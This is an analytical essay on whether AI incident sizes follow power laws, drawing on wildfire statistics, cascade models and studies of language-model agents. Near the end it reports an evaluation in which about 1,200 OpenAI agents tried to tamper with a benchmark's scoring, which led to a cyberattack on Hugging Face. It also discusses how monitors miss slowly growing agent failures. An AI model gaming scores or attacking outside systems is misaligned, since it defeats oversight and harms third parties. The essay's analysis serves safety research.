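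The most recent studies have moved further from a single law. Tozar and Topuz (2026), in *Global wildfire dynamics in the Anthropocene*, used satellite maps of burned areas in California, Greece, Portugal and Central Siberia from 2001 to 2023. They fitted each region and year separately where there were enough large fires, and the lognormal fitted better than the power law in all 81 cases. The fitted power-law exponents averaged 1.73 and showed no trend over the 23 years, even though fire activity had intensified. To test how the choice of curve affects forecasts, they also simulated fires at a continental scale with values taken from Siberia. The power law overestimated the total burned area by a factor of about 8.3 relative to a lognormal constrained by physical limits.

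*Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires* (Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues, 2026) used records of 30,331 large US fires from 1984 to 2024 and fitted curves to the 41 largest in each of 70 ecological regions. A curve that becomes a power law at large sizes fitted better than the lognormal in 53% of regions and worse in 47%. When the study divided the country into ten larger administrative regions instead, the best fit in six of them was a third curve, the Weibull, whose tail eventually thins out faster than any power law. The best description of the tail therefore depended on where the regional borders were drawn, and 41 fires are probably too few to distinguish such similar curves.

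The exponents varied between regions even more than the choice of curve did. In fits to all the large fires, α far out in the tail was as low as 1.8 in parts of the mountain West and Alaska, and above 5 in the humid Southeast. A fire ten times larger would be about six times rarer with an α of 1.8, and at least ten thousand times rarer with an α above 5. Fits to only the 41 largest fires gave a median α of about 2.7.

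Asadian and colleagues also tested how well a curve fitted to all the fires describes the biggest ones, which is close to the question a safety team would ask. In 2024 the Smokehouse Creek Fire became the largest on record in its region of the southern Plains. A lognormal fitted to every large fire there gave a fire of that size a yearly probability of about 1 in 9,000, while one fitted to only the 41 largest gave about 1 in 600. In the region where the two estimates differed most, they differed more than a thousandfold. The all-fires curve overestimated the size of the once-in-a-century fire in 41 regions and underestimated it in 29, so applying the same correction everywhere would not fix it. The comparison favours the curve fitted to the largest fires, because it was judged on the same extreme fires it was fitted to. A fairer test would leave the largest fires out of both fits.

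No single power law passes these tests, either for the world or for the United States. Fire sizes are still heavy-tailed, though. In *PyroStack* (2026), a dataset of 6,994 US fires, the largest 10% account for 72% of the burned area. Local power laws also remain useful summaries over limited ranges. Malamud and colleagues proposed using the slope for small and medium fires to estimate the frequency of very large ones, but this has worked poorly.

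*Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013) explains that a single power law requires the ratio between the rate at which fires go out and the rate at which they grow to be constant at every size, a condition it calls rather restrictive. If α is 1.3, for example, half the fires that reach any given size must stop before they grow tenfold, whether they start at one acre or at ten thousand. But a small fire may go out because a crew reaches it or it runs into a road, while a very large one may burn until the weather changes, and these different causes need not produce the same ratio. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) provides some direct evidence. It found that the conditions that best explain the size of ordinary US fires differ from those that explain extreme ones. The two largest fires in its data were far bigger than any in the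 years used to fit the model.

### Whether putting out small fires makes large ones more likely

A popular argument about wildfires is that putting out small fires makes disasters worse, because the unburned fuel accumulates until a fire escapes control and burns all of it. If the argument also applied to AI, a team that eliminated every minor failure would be setting itself up for a major one, so it matters how strong the argument is for forests.

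The argument is correct in the model, almost by construction. Stopping a fire at its first tree has the same effect as removing the lightning strike, so suppression raises p/f. In the table above, when lightning becomes 512 times rarer, the average fire becomes about 455 times larger, and the total number of trees burned falls by less than 5%. Trees in the model die only by fire, so every tree that escapes one fire has to burn in another. Real trees also rot, and people cut them down. The model also has no weather, and its fires always burn the entire grove.

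More realistic work supports part of the argument. Gang et al. (2022), in *Sand and Fire*, compared sandpile simulations with wildfire histories from Florida, California and Georgia, and found that more prescribed burning (fires that managers set deliberately to reduce fuel) went with fewer large wildfires. This is only an association, because the three states differ in much besides their burning policies. *System-level feedbacks of active fire regimes in large landscapes* used landscape simulations and found that years with large fires were rare where more than 40% of the land had too little fuel to carry a fire well, although weather was still a main driver of large fires.

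The best-known contrary evidence comes from California's shrublands. In *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes*, Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999) found in the state's fire history that fires had become neither larger nor less frequent since 1910, and that the area burned had not declined. If suppression had been building up fuel, the area burned should first have fallen, and the fires that escaped should then have grown. Large fires also did not depend on old vegetation, so burning patches of it in advance would be unlikely to prevent them. Keeley and colleagues argued that suppression had mainly offset the extra ignitions from a growing population. *Large, high-intensity fire events in Southern California shrublands* (2009) reviews more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports, which describe large, intense fires in the region well before modern suppression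 began.

This evidence is strong for shrubland, but it doesn't settle the question for forests where frequent small fires once kept fuel low. *Wilderness shapes contemporary fire size distributions* (Haire, McGarigal and Miller, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that recent burns can limit the size of later fires. The researchers chose wilderness areas in the western United States because managers there are more likely to let fires burn, which makes these areas the closest available comparison to land without fire suppression.

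A newer version of the argument does not depend on fuel building up. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* argues that crews mostly stop mild fires, so the fires that remain are those that burn in extreme conditions. The paper calls this selection effect "suppression bias". In its simulations, the bias had a larger effect over a human lifetime than either fuel accumulation or climate change alone. According to *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of the work, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1% account for 98% of the burned area. The claim that crews stop the easy fires first is much less open to dispute than the size of the effect, which depends on how the simulation represents firefighting.

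When fitting a slope, suppression bias may matter more than fuel. Where crews stop most fires early, the sizes of small fires depend on how quickly the crews arrive, and the sizes of large ones depend on wind, drought and terrain. A slope fitted to the small fires would therefore mostly measure the fire service's response, and cutting the service's budget would change the slope even if the forest stayed the same. AI incidents that a monitor or human reviewer stops early would have the same problem, so the record would need to state which incidents were stopped and which ended on their own.

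### What an incident record would have to share with fire records

Fire records are good enough for analysts to have discovered that the power law fails for fires. To test a slope for AI incidents the same way, a team would first need a physical measure of size comparable to burned area, which means the same in Alaska as in Portugal. Even with such a measure, analysts have to decide where one event ends. For example, Asadian and colleagues split fires at the borders of their ecological regions, so a fire that crossed a border counted as two smaller ones.

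Physical size also does not measure harm. The area burned worldwide in 2025 was the second lowest in about 25 years of satellite records, yet 2025 was the costliest year for wildfires, according to Wyoming Public Media's *How much does wildfire size matter?* (2026). A slope fitted to acres burned would not have shown that high cost.

The record would also have to include nearly all the large events. The US database that Asadian and colleagues used aims to map every fire above 1,000 acres in the west and 500 acres in the east. Those figures serve as its completeness thresholds, the sizes above which it records practically every fire. Satellites such as those Tozar and Topuz used detect burned areas whether or not anyone on the ground reports them. An unreported AI incident usually leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to find.

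Finally, researchers would have to know the conditions in which each event began. Fire agencies can often say whether a fire was deliberate, what vegetation it burned in and what the weather was like, so researchers can fit different regions separately. *PyroStack* labels fires as wild, prescribed or unknown, and the prescribed ones are smaller, shorter and more common at other times of year. A slope fitted to both kinds together would describe neither. An AI record that mixes failures from controlled tests with failures in ordinary use would have the same flaw, unless each entry included the type of failure, what the system had permission to do and who was watching.

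## Other processes that produce the same slope, and the evidence from AI agents

Several processes other than self-organized criticality produce power laws without avalanches, and some are easier to imagine in AI systems than sandpile dynamics. Each suggests a different way to make large failures rarer, so a safety team needs to know which process is producing them.

### Harm that grows until someone contains it

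The simplest alternative to self-organized criticality combines growth with a delay before containment. Suppose a faulty AI agent starts corrupting records, and the damage grows exponentially at rate g until someone stops it. Damage that starts at x₀ reaches x₀·e^(gt) after time t. Suppose also that an ongoing incident is equally likely to be contained in any minute, however long it has lasted. If d is the containment rate, incidents last 1/d on average, and a share e^(−dt) are still running after time t.

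To reach size x, an incident has to keep running until time ln(x/x₀)/g. The share that do is

P(x) = e^(−d·ln(x/x₀)/g) = (x/x₀)^(−d/g).

This is an exact power law with an exceedance slope of −d/g, so α = 1 + d/g. The incidents don't affect one another, nothing builds up between them, and no part of the system is near a critical point. The line is straight because harm grows exponentially while the number of incidents still running shrinks exponentially.

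If harm doubles every hour, g is about 0.69 per hour, and a thousandfold increase takes almost ten hours. When containment takes one hour on average, about 5 incidents in 100,000 last that long. When it takes two hours, about 7 in 1,000 do, almost 150 times as many. The change would be hard to notice from the median incident, which grows 1.6-fold in the first case and 2.6-fold in the second.

The exponent α falls from 2.44 to 1.72 between the two cases. It reaches 2, where the mean becomes infinite, when the average containment time is 1/g, or about 87 minutes. A team whose average containment time rose from one hour to two would therefore go from a finite expected loss to one that depends on the upper cutoff.

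Irregular growth can also produce a power-law tail. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) recounts a result by Reed and Hughes that power-law tails appear when processes that grow exponentially on average stop at random times. The result covers both branching processes and random multiplication. Irregular growth also makes the tail heavier than steady growth at the same typical rate. For example, if harm either quadruples or stays the same each hour, with equal probability, it still typically doubles per hour over many hours. With an average containment time of one hour, the chance that harm grows at least a thousandfold is then about 6 in 10,000, compared with about 5 in 100,000 under steady doubling.

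The assumption about containment times can also be relaxed. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) used the same mechanism to explain case counts across counties, where outbreaks had been growing for different lengths of time. Only the longest durations affected the tail, and their frequency had to fall exponentially. *Modulated Branching Processes, Origins of Power Laws and Queueing Duality* (2007) proves a similar result under quite general conditions.

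A hard time limit breaks the power-law pattern. If every agent session ends after eight hours, harm that doubles hourly cannot exceed 256 times its starting size unless it continues to grow without the agent. The log-log plot would follow a straight line until that size and then stop.

### Systems designed against expected shocks

A second rival explanation applies to carefully engineered systems. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle proposed that good design can produce a power law. They imagined a forester who plants trees on a 32×32 grid and leaves some sites empty as firebreaks. The forester knows where sparks are likely to land and wants as many trees as possible to survive.

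The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks are common, which divides that area into small cells, and few where sparks are rare, so a fire there burns a large cell. Fire sizes then have a power-law tail even though the sparks thin out across the grid like the tail of a bell curve. The planted forest is also much denser than a critical one. In one version of the model, more than 90% of sites still held trees after an average spark.

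This efficiency makes the system fragile. When Carlson and Doyle optimized a forest for one pattern of sparks and then let sparks land evenly, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) therefore predicts large losses from shocks that the designer judged too rare to need much protection, and from shocks or flaws that the designer did not consider at all. An AI developer that tests mostly against common kinds of misuse could produce the same pattern.

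Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned the idea into a formula. Each kind of event i has a probability pᵢ, a loss lᵢ and a share rᵢ of a limited protective resource. The designer minimizes the expected loss, Σpᵢlᵢ, while keeping Σrᵢ within the budget. For fires, the resource is the density of barriers. Because barriers are lines and burned areas are surfaces, the loss falls as the square of the resource, at least for fires well above the smallest size. The best allocation is then

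rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/3), which gives lᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(−2/3).

A type of fire that is a thousand times less likely than another gets a tenth of the protection and burns a hundred times the area. Solving for probability as a function of area burned gives a density with α = 1.5 and an exceedance slope of −1/2.

They compared this prediction with 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land from 1986 to 1995, one of the records Malamud and colleagues used to support the critical forest-fire model. The HOT curve fitted very well, but the critical model's slope of −0.15 was much too shallow. The agreement is more impressive because the HOT slope of −1/2 came from geometry rather than from the fire data, although two other quantities in the curve were fitted.

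HOT also predicts steeper slopes in landscapes with fewer dimensions, whereas critical models predict shallower ones. Doyle and Carlson reported that brush fires in California's rugged terrain matched the one-dimensional version of HOT, with a slope of −1.

A later study weakens the case for HOT as the cause. Moritz, Morais and colleagues, including Carlson and Doyle, fitted the curve to all the 1998 fire records and to about 800 fires in Los Padres National Forest in California (*Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, 2005). They then ran a detailed fire simulator that modelled terrain, weather and regrowth but contained no optimization. The simulated fires matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly, except for the two largest. The team suggested that natural vegetation may already be organized in a HOT-like way, but acknowledged that the match did not prove it.

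The choice of dimension was also less certain than it had seemed. Los Padres is mostly shrubland, yet the team fitted its fires with the two-dimensional slope of −1/2 and an upper cutoff, not with the slope of −1 that Doyle and Carlson had used for brush fires. The two records differ, but either slope could fit if the curve is allowed an upper cutoff. Another version of HOT, in which the designer spreads resources continuously, predicts a slope of −1.5 in two dimensions.

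*Re-inventing Willis* raises a more basic objection, that Carlson and Doyle obtained their power law by assuming two others. In the fire version, one of these relates barriers to burned area. This doesn't make the theory wrong, but the slope is only as reliable as that relation. Nobody has measured the corresponding relation between testing effort and harm for AI systems.

Moritz and colleagues also warned against extending a plain power law to large fires. Their formula includes a maximum fire size, which they set at 1,000 square kilometres for Los Padres, just above the largest recorded fire of 890 square kilometres. A team without a record of large events would have no way to choose this maximum.

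### Multiplied factors and mixtures

The loss from an AI incident might be the product of the number of machines an agent can reach, the number of records on each, the share of records it corrupts, and the cost of restoring each record. When many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve. The loss therefore tends toward a lognormal distribution, even without feedback or a critical state.

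A wide lognormal is hard to tell from a power law over a limited range. If m is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of size, the exponent at size x is

α(x) = 1 + ln(x/m)/σ².

In a lognormal distribution with σ = 3, about two-thirds of events lie within a factor of 20 of the median, and the exponent rises by only about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in size. About 1% of events reach a thousand times the median. If a straight line is matched to the curve at that size and extended to a million times the median, it predicts that one event in 41,000 will be that large, but the true figure is one in 480,000.

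The lognormal and the growth-until-containment power law are closely related. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) explains that random growth gives a lognormal if every case runs for the same length of time, but power-law tails if the running times are exponentially distributed. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution using uniformly distributed* (2024) describes the power-law version as a mixture of lognormals, one for each running time. Two companies with identical agents could therefore have different incident-size tails if one shuts down every faulty agent at the end of a shift and the other waits for someone to notice the fault.

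Other mixtures can produce a nearly straight line from ingredients that have no heavy tail at all. Take a record with three kinds of failure, each with exponentially distributed losses:

- 1,000 minor failures with an average loss of $1,000
- 100 moderate failures with an average loss of $10,000
- 10 serious failures with an average loss of $100,000

The expected number of losses is 468 at $1,000 or more, 46 at $10,000 or more, and 3.7 at $100,000 or more. Each tenfold increase in size makes losses 10 to 13 times rarer, which looks like a power law with α close to 2. Extending that power law gives 0.37 losses of $1 million or more, but the true expectation is about 0.0005 because the record contains no fourth kind of failure with larger losses. Mixing periods with different failure rates can have a similar effect, as can the mix of sparse and dense patches that Grassberger found in the forest-fire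 model.

### What each explanation advises

These explanations differ in what they predict about timing, triggers and subgroups.

| Process | Why some events are large | What would make them rarer | What to look for besides the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality | One failure sets off others | Looser coupling between components | Long causal chains, and a cutoff that grows with the system |
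| Growth until containment | Nobody stops the incident for a long time | Faster detection and shutdown | Log of size rises in proportion to duration |
| Highly optimized tolerance | The shock was one the design neglected | Wider assumptions and spare protection | Large events come from triggers rated unlikely beforehand |
| Multiplied factors | Several factors are high at once | Limits on the largest factors, such as access | The exponent rises steadily with size |
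| Mixture of processes | A rarer, more severe kind of failure occurred | Separate measures for each kind | The line disappears when the record is split by kind |

Which remedy helps depends on how the harm develops. If a fault spreads through a network of agents in seconds, cutting the human response time from two hours to one will hardly help. If harm grows slowly inside a single agent, separating that agent from the others will not stop it. A team that adds protection only against past failures may make the next unfamiliar failure worse, because highly optimized tolerance (HOT) systems gain efficiency by omitting protection against events that seem unlikely.

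Growth until containment is the easiest process to test, because a team needs only start times, end times and sizes. Halving the average containment time should double the exceedance slope, for example from −0.72 to −1.44. If response times fell substantially and the slope stayed the same, some other process would be producing it.

To test for HOT, Carlson and Doyle suggest disturbing the design. If a system's behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged, or when specialized parts are replaced with more random ones, design is probably the cause. An AI team could try this in a test environment by shuffling permissions or removing one safeguard. It could also compare its large incidents with the risk assessments written before deployment, if nobody has revised them since.

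Fire researchers have needed this kind of extra evidence too. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses the shapes of burned areas as well as their sizes to distinguish HOT from self-organized criticality. Povak, Hessburg and Salter (2014), who fitted power laws to more than 12,000 California fires, note that self-organized criticality attributes fire sizes to causes inside the forest, such as earlier fires and regrowth. But the largest fires often follow extreme weather, which comes from outside the forest. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) also says that HOT and self-organized criticality differ mainly in how they explain large events.

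More than one process can operate at once. A fault could begin with a trigger that no one had tested for, spread from agent to agent, and grow until someone intervened. The slope would then reflect all three processes, and no one could predict from the slope alone how much fixing one of them would change it.

### Error avalanches in single agents

In *World Model Science*, a paper released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Song and Cai (2027) tested agents built on language models for signs of self-organized criticality. At each step of a task, they compared the situation implied by the agent's messages and actions with the true situation in the benchmark's records. The distance between the two is the agent's error at that step.

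An error avalanche is an unbroken run of steps in which the error stays above a fixed threshold, and its size is the sum of the errors over the run. Unlike the topplings in a sandpile avalanche, the errors in a run need not cause one another. A single mistake that the agent never corrects counts as one long avalanche.

The 22 experiments covered controlled puzzles, simulated retail and airline customer service, general-assistant questions, simulated household tasks, questions that require several documents, and the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules decide which cells live or die. In the puzzles, Song and Cai added stress and recorded how often the agent's picture of the task collapsed. The amount of stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is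 no better than guessing.

Stress that arose naturally was a much weaker predictor. In the retail tasks, early signs of stress predicted later failures with an AUROC of only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted them about as well, and adding the stress measure helped only slightly. This matters for self-organized criticality because the theory requires a system to reach the critical state by itself. An agent that collapses when experimenters push it has a breaking point, but that doesn't show that ordinary use drives it there.

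The sizes of retail avalanches did not follow a pure power law either. A lognormal and a power law with an upper cutoff both fitted better. Independent errors at the same average rate would have produced less clustering and fewer large bursts than the agents did. A simple model without cascades, in which the agent switches between a correct and an incorrect state and tends to stay in whichever it is in, explained more of the clustering.

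Song and Cai also found that the largest avalanche in the puzzles grew from 7 to 490 as tasks became longer. They count this as support for finite-size scaling, in which the upper cutoff grows with the size of the system. This support is weak because, under almost any theory, an agent that goes wrong early and never recovers will produce a larger total error on a longer task.

Another reported power law describes how the gap between two runs of a task widens over time. In puzzles where each step depended on at least two levels of earlier steps, a power law fit this widening better than an exponential in about two-thirds of cases. The average advantage was less than one unit on the AIC, a standard score for comparing fitted curves, and statisticians usually treat differences below two as negligible. Even a clear result would not show how often large failures occur.

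The paper's abstract overstates the evidence, and its conclusion describes the results more accurately. The abstract reports "power-law behavior" across long agent interactions, and the introduction refers to power-law error cascades. But the conclusion states that the evidence "does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime" and that simple persistence explains part of the avalanche structure. The paper's summary table also rates the evidence on avalanche tails as only partial.

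In the general-assistant tasks, agents often lost track of the overall situation and then took actions that were individually valid. A monitor that checked each action separately would probably miss such a failure, so the error would have longer to grow before it was contained.

### Cascades in groups of agents

Groups of agents look more like a sandpile, because one agent's output can trigger activity in others. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, ran groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents on question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning tasks. They arranged the agents in different communication networks, such as chains, stars and meshes, and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. They defined a cascade as all the delegated subtasks, revised or contradicted claims, and merged results that followed from one initial claim.

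Truncated power laws fitted to five measures of cascade size had exponents between 2.16 and 2.71. The exponent for total activity was 2.22. Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well two curves fit the same data, favoured the truncated power law over both the lognormal and the pure power law for all five measures.

For chains of delegated subtasks, the overall power-law fit started at 5 events, and the cutoff parameter ranged from 15 to 61 events depending on the task and network. The power law therefore held over at most about a factor of ten in size before the cutoff began to dominate. The paper reports exponents between 2 and 3 in all conditions, but its detailed results range from 1.82 to 3.07.

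In those detailed results, switching from a chain to a star lowers the exponent by exactly 0.16 for every task and measure listed, and switching from a chain to a mesh lowers it by exactly 0.30. Separate fits to real data would normally vary by at least a few hundredths, so someone should check the exponents against the raw data before relying on them.

The size of the largest cascade grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so a group 64 times larger had a largest cascade about 34 times larger. Venkatesh and Cui note that this is close to the growth expected from the fitted exponent. But they also gave larger groups larger workloads, so we can't attribute the growth to the number of agents alone.

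Venkatesh and Cui propose a rich-get-richer process, another well-known source of power laws that differs from both the sandpile and the rivals above. Agents preferred to build on claims that had already attracted activity, so those claims attracted even more. This mechanism also leads to different advice. Venkatesh and Cui prompted the agents to merge their results whenever a cascade expanded faster than the agents were combining its parts, rather than loosening the connections between agents. Task success improved, and the heavy tail remained.

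Runs succeeded most often at moderate levels of activity. Among the most active runs, 68% failed and the rest succeeded, so fitting a slope to cascade sizes would mix productive teamwork with breakdowns.

Cascades among agents need not follow a power law. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. They used four posts and three networks, and ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting levels of sharing. In many settings, the outcome changed abruptly as the starting level rose. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached about 73% of agents once 1.6% had shared it at the start.

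With a tipping point like this, small cascades are a poor guide to large ones. A team would see only minor events until the threshold was crossed, and then most agents would be involved. A line fitted to the minor events would not predict that jump.

Baumann and Starnini predicted the tipping points from the responses of single agents. They asked agents the same question many times, varying how many contacts an agent had and how many of those had shared the post, and put the measured responses into a standard theory of cascades. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, but only when the measurements included the number of contacts. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. All the agents ran on one small model and had no memory of earlier decisions,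 so the method has not yet been tested on more capable agents.

Where faulty agents sit in a network can matter as much as how many there are. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents that tried to agree on a word, using behaviour extracted from four language models. They then added agents that always insisted on a different word, in populations of 10,000. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, overturning the convention typically took 3% of the population if these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. An incident record that listed only the number of malfunctioning agents would omit their positions, which strongly affected how many were needed in these simulations.

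These four studies measured errors on benchmarks, coordination between agents, shares of a post and agreement on a word, all in controlled tasks or simulations, so none measured harm in deployment. Passaro and colleagues cite a case with real consequences. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, and their efforts led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agents were taking part in an evaluation rather than serving customers, and a slope can't be fitted to a single incident.

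## Fitting the slope and testing the fit

The most common way to measure a slope is to sort the sizes into bins, plot the counts on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line by least squares, meaning the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. This can go badly wrong even when the data follow a power law exactly. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent in several ways:

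| Method | Estimated α | Error reported by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal-width bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with up to 500 logarithmic bins | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through the unbinned cumulative plot | 2.487 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

At α = 1.39, events ten times larger would be about 2.5 times rarer. The true factor is 32.

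### Why the line through the histogram is too flat

As in Newman's test, the nearly empty bins on the right cause the problem. With 10,000 values, a threshold of 1 and bins 0.1 wide, the expected count per bin falls below one at a size of about 19. About 125 values are larger than that, scattered over thousands of bins. Most of these bins are empty, and the fit leaves them out because zero has no logarithm. Nearly all the others hold a single value, so they form a flat row at a height of one. At a size of 464, which is typical for the largest of 10,000 values, the true expected count is about 0.0003, but a bin there that holds one value is plotted at one. Least squares gives each of these bins as much weight as a bin with a thousand values, so the flat row makes the fitted line less steep.

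Wider bins help, but not reliably. Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, found only a modest bias when each bin was twice as wide as the one before. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also doubled the bin widths, using whole numbers with a true α of 2.5, but their estimates averaged 1.78 over 50 repetitions.

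The reported standard errors don't show how far the estimates are from the truth. The estimate of 1.39 is off by 22 times its reported standard error. A high R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, doesn't establish that the data follow a power law, because a lognormal sample can also produce a high R².

Fitting the cumulative plot works much better here, because each point is a count of all the events above it, so it fluctuates less. But the regression formula treats the points as independent, even though neighbouring points include almost the same events. Its error estimate of 0.0003 is therefore about fifty times smaller than the error any unbiased method could achieve with 10,000 values.

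Researchers still fit lines to log-log histograms. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) does this and estimates the slope's uncertainty by moving each end of the fitted range by one bin. This shows how much the slope depends on the range, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the ranges share.

### Maximum likelihood, worked by hand

Maximum likelihood needs no plot. It picks the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n tail events, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

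ln L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln xmin − α Σ ln(xᵢ/xmin).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(xᵢ/xmin), and so

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/xmin).

The hat marks an estimate. The formula takes the natural log of each event's size divided by the threshold, averages these logs over all events at or above the threshold, and adds one to the reciprocal of that average. It uses each event once without grouping events into bins, so empty bins cannot distort the estimate.

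Here are ten invented incidents, with a threshold of $1,000:

| Loss ($) | 1,050 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(loss/1,000) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 2.30 |

The logarithms add up to 6.69, so α̂ = 1 + 10/6.69 = 2.49. If the largest loss had been $100,000 instead of $10,000, the estimate would have been 2.11.

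The standard error is approximately (α̂ − 1)/√n, which is 0.47 here. A 95% interval of about two standard errors either way runs from 1.57 to 3.42. At the low end, losses ten times larger are about 4 times rarer, and at the high end they are about 260 times rarer. With so few events, the estimator also overstates α − 1, on average by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 11% for ten events. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 events as a rough minimum for a reliable estimate.

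Even 50 tail events leave the slope uncertain. If α̂ = 2.5, the standard error is 0.21 and the 95% interval is about 2.08 to 2.92. Across that interval, a tenfold increase in size could make events anywhere from 12 to 83 times rarer. Forecasts become more uncertain the further the fit is extrapolated. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 860 tail events. An AI team may have thousands of incidents on file and still have far fewer than that in the tail, because only those above the threshold count.

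Even this interval is too narrow in practice, because the formula assumes the analyst knows the correct threshold. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues fitted α = 2.4 to 547 tail events. The formula gives an error of 0.06, but they report 0.2, presumably because their figure includes uncertainty about the threshold. They report the number of tail events as 547 ± 1,663.

### Choosing the tail threshold

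If the threshold is too low, the fit includes events that don't follow the power law. For example, if the team had set it at $500 and had recorded no incidents between $500 and $1,000, every logarithm would grow by 0.69, and the same ten losses would give α̂ = 1.73 instead of 2.49. Setting the threshold too high discards good data and widens the error. Maximum likelihood can't be used to choose the threshold, because each choice leaves a different set of events to fit.

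Clauset and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law. In the ten-incident example, the fitted law puts 67.5% of losses above $1,300, while six of the ten are above it. This is the widest gap between the curves, so the KS distance is about 0.075. The analyst tries each observed size as the threshold, fits α to the events at or above it, measures the KS distance, and keeps the threshold with the smallest distance. The distance tends to be large when the threshold is too low, because the law doesn't fit the smaller events, or too high, because the few remaining events can differ from the law by chance.

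On simulated data in which the power law faded out gradually below the threshold, the rule needed about 1,000 tail events to work well. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) finds in a theoretical analysis that, even with unlimited data, the share of events the rule keeps still varies at random from one sample to the next, and the rule tends to set the threshold too high.

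There is no agreed replacement. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and observe that analysts often ignore the uncertainty of the choice afterwards. The methods they review mostly serve a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. The share of tail events that exceed a threshold u by more than y is

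(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the curve is exponential, and when ξ is negative, sizes have a maximum. A team that fits this curve can therefore discover that its tail isn't heavy, which the plain power-law formula can never reveal.

The choice of curve also affects how much the estimates depend on the threshold. Belzile and Davison used summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016 to estimate the level that daily rain should exceed once in a century. Their estimates from a pure power law kept rising as lower thresholds included more days, while those from the generalized Pareto curve hardly changed.

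### Testing whether a power law fits at all

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* points out that the estimate depends on the sizes only through their geometric mean. Ten incidents of $1,952 each would also give α̂ = 2.49.

A separate test has to establish whether the fit is acceptable. Clauset and colleagues use a bootstrap, which compares the real data with many simulated records:

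1. Fit the threshold and α to the real data and note the KS distance.
2. Generate a record of the same length. Above the threshold, draw sizes from the fitted power law. Below it, draw at random from the real sizes.
3. Fit a new threshold and a new α to the simulated record, and note its KS distance from its own fit.
4. Repeat about 2,500 times, which is enough to find the p-value to within 0.01.

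The p-value is the share of simulated records whose distance is larger than the real record's. The cutoff for rejection is 0.1, as it was for the wildfires.

Analysts often get the third step wrong. Each simulated dataset must be compared with a curve fitted to it, because the real data were compared with a curve fitted to them. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* gives a case with 1,000 values in which the correct p-value is 0.06, while a textbook formula that ignores the fitting gives 0.22. The formula would therefore keep a power law that the correct test rejects at the 0.1 level. *A self-organized compression network arrests epithelial proliferation* (2025), a study of cell growth, generated 500 simulated datasets but compared all of them with the curve fitted to the real data, which inflates the p-value in the same way. Software adds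 to the problem because the Python package "powerlaw" does not include the bootstrap test, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

Passing the test is weak evidence of a power law when the sample is small. The ten invented losses would pass easily, because nearly every random sample of ten from a true power law has a KS distance above 0.075. Clauset and colleagues tested samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, which isn't heavy-tailed. With 100 events or fewer, all three had average p-values above 0.1, so a high p-value from 50 incidents mostly reflects the small sample.

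### Comparing the power law with its rivals

The more useful question is often whether another curve would do as well. The likelihood-ratio test fits both curves to the same tail events and adds up the differences in log-density:

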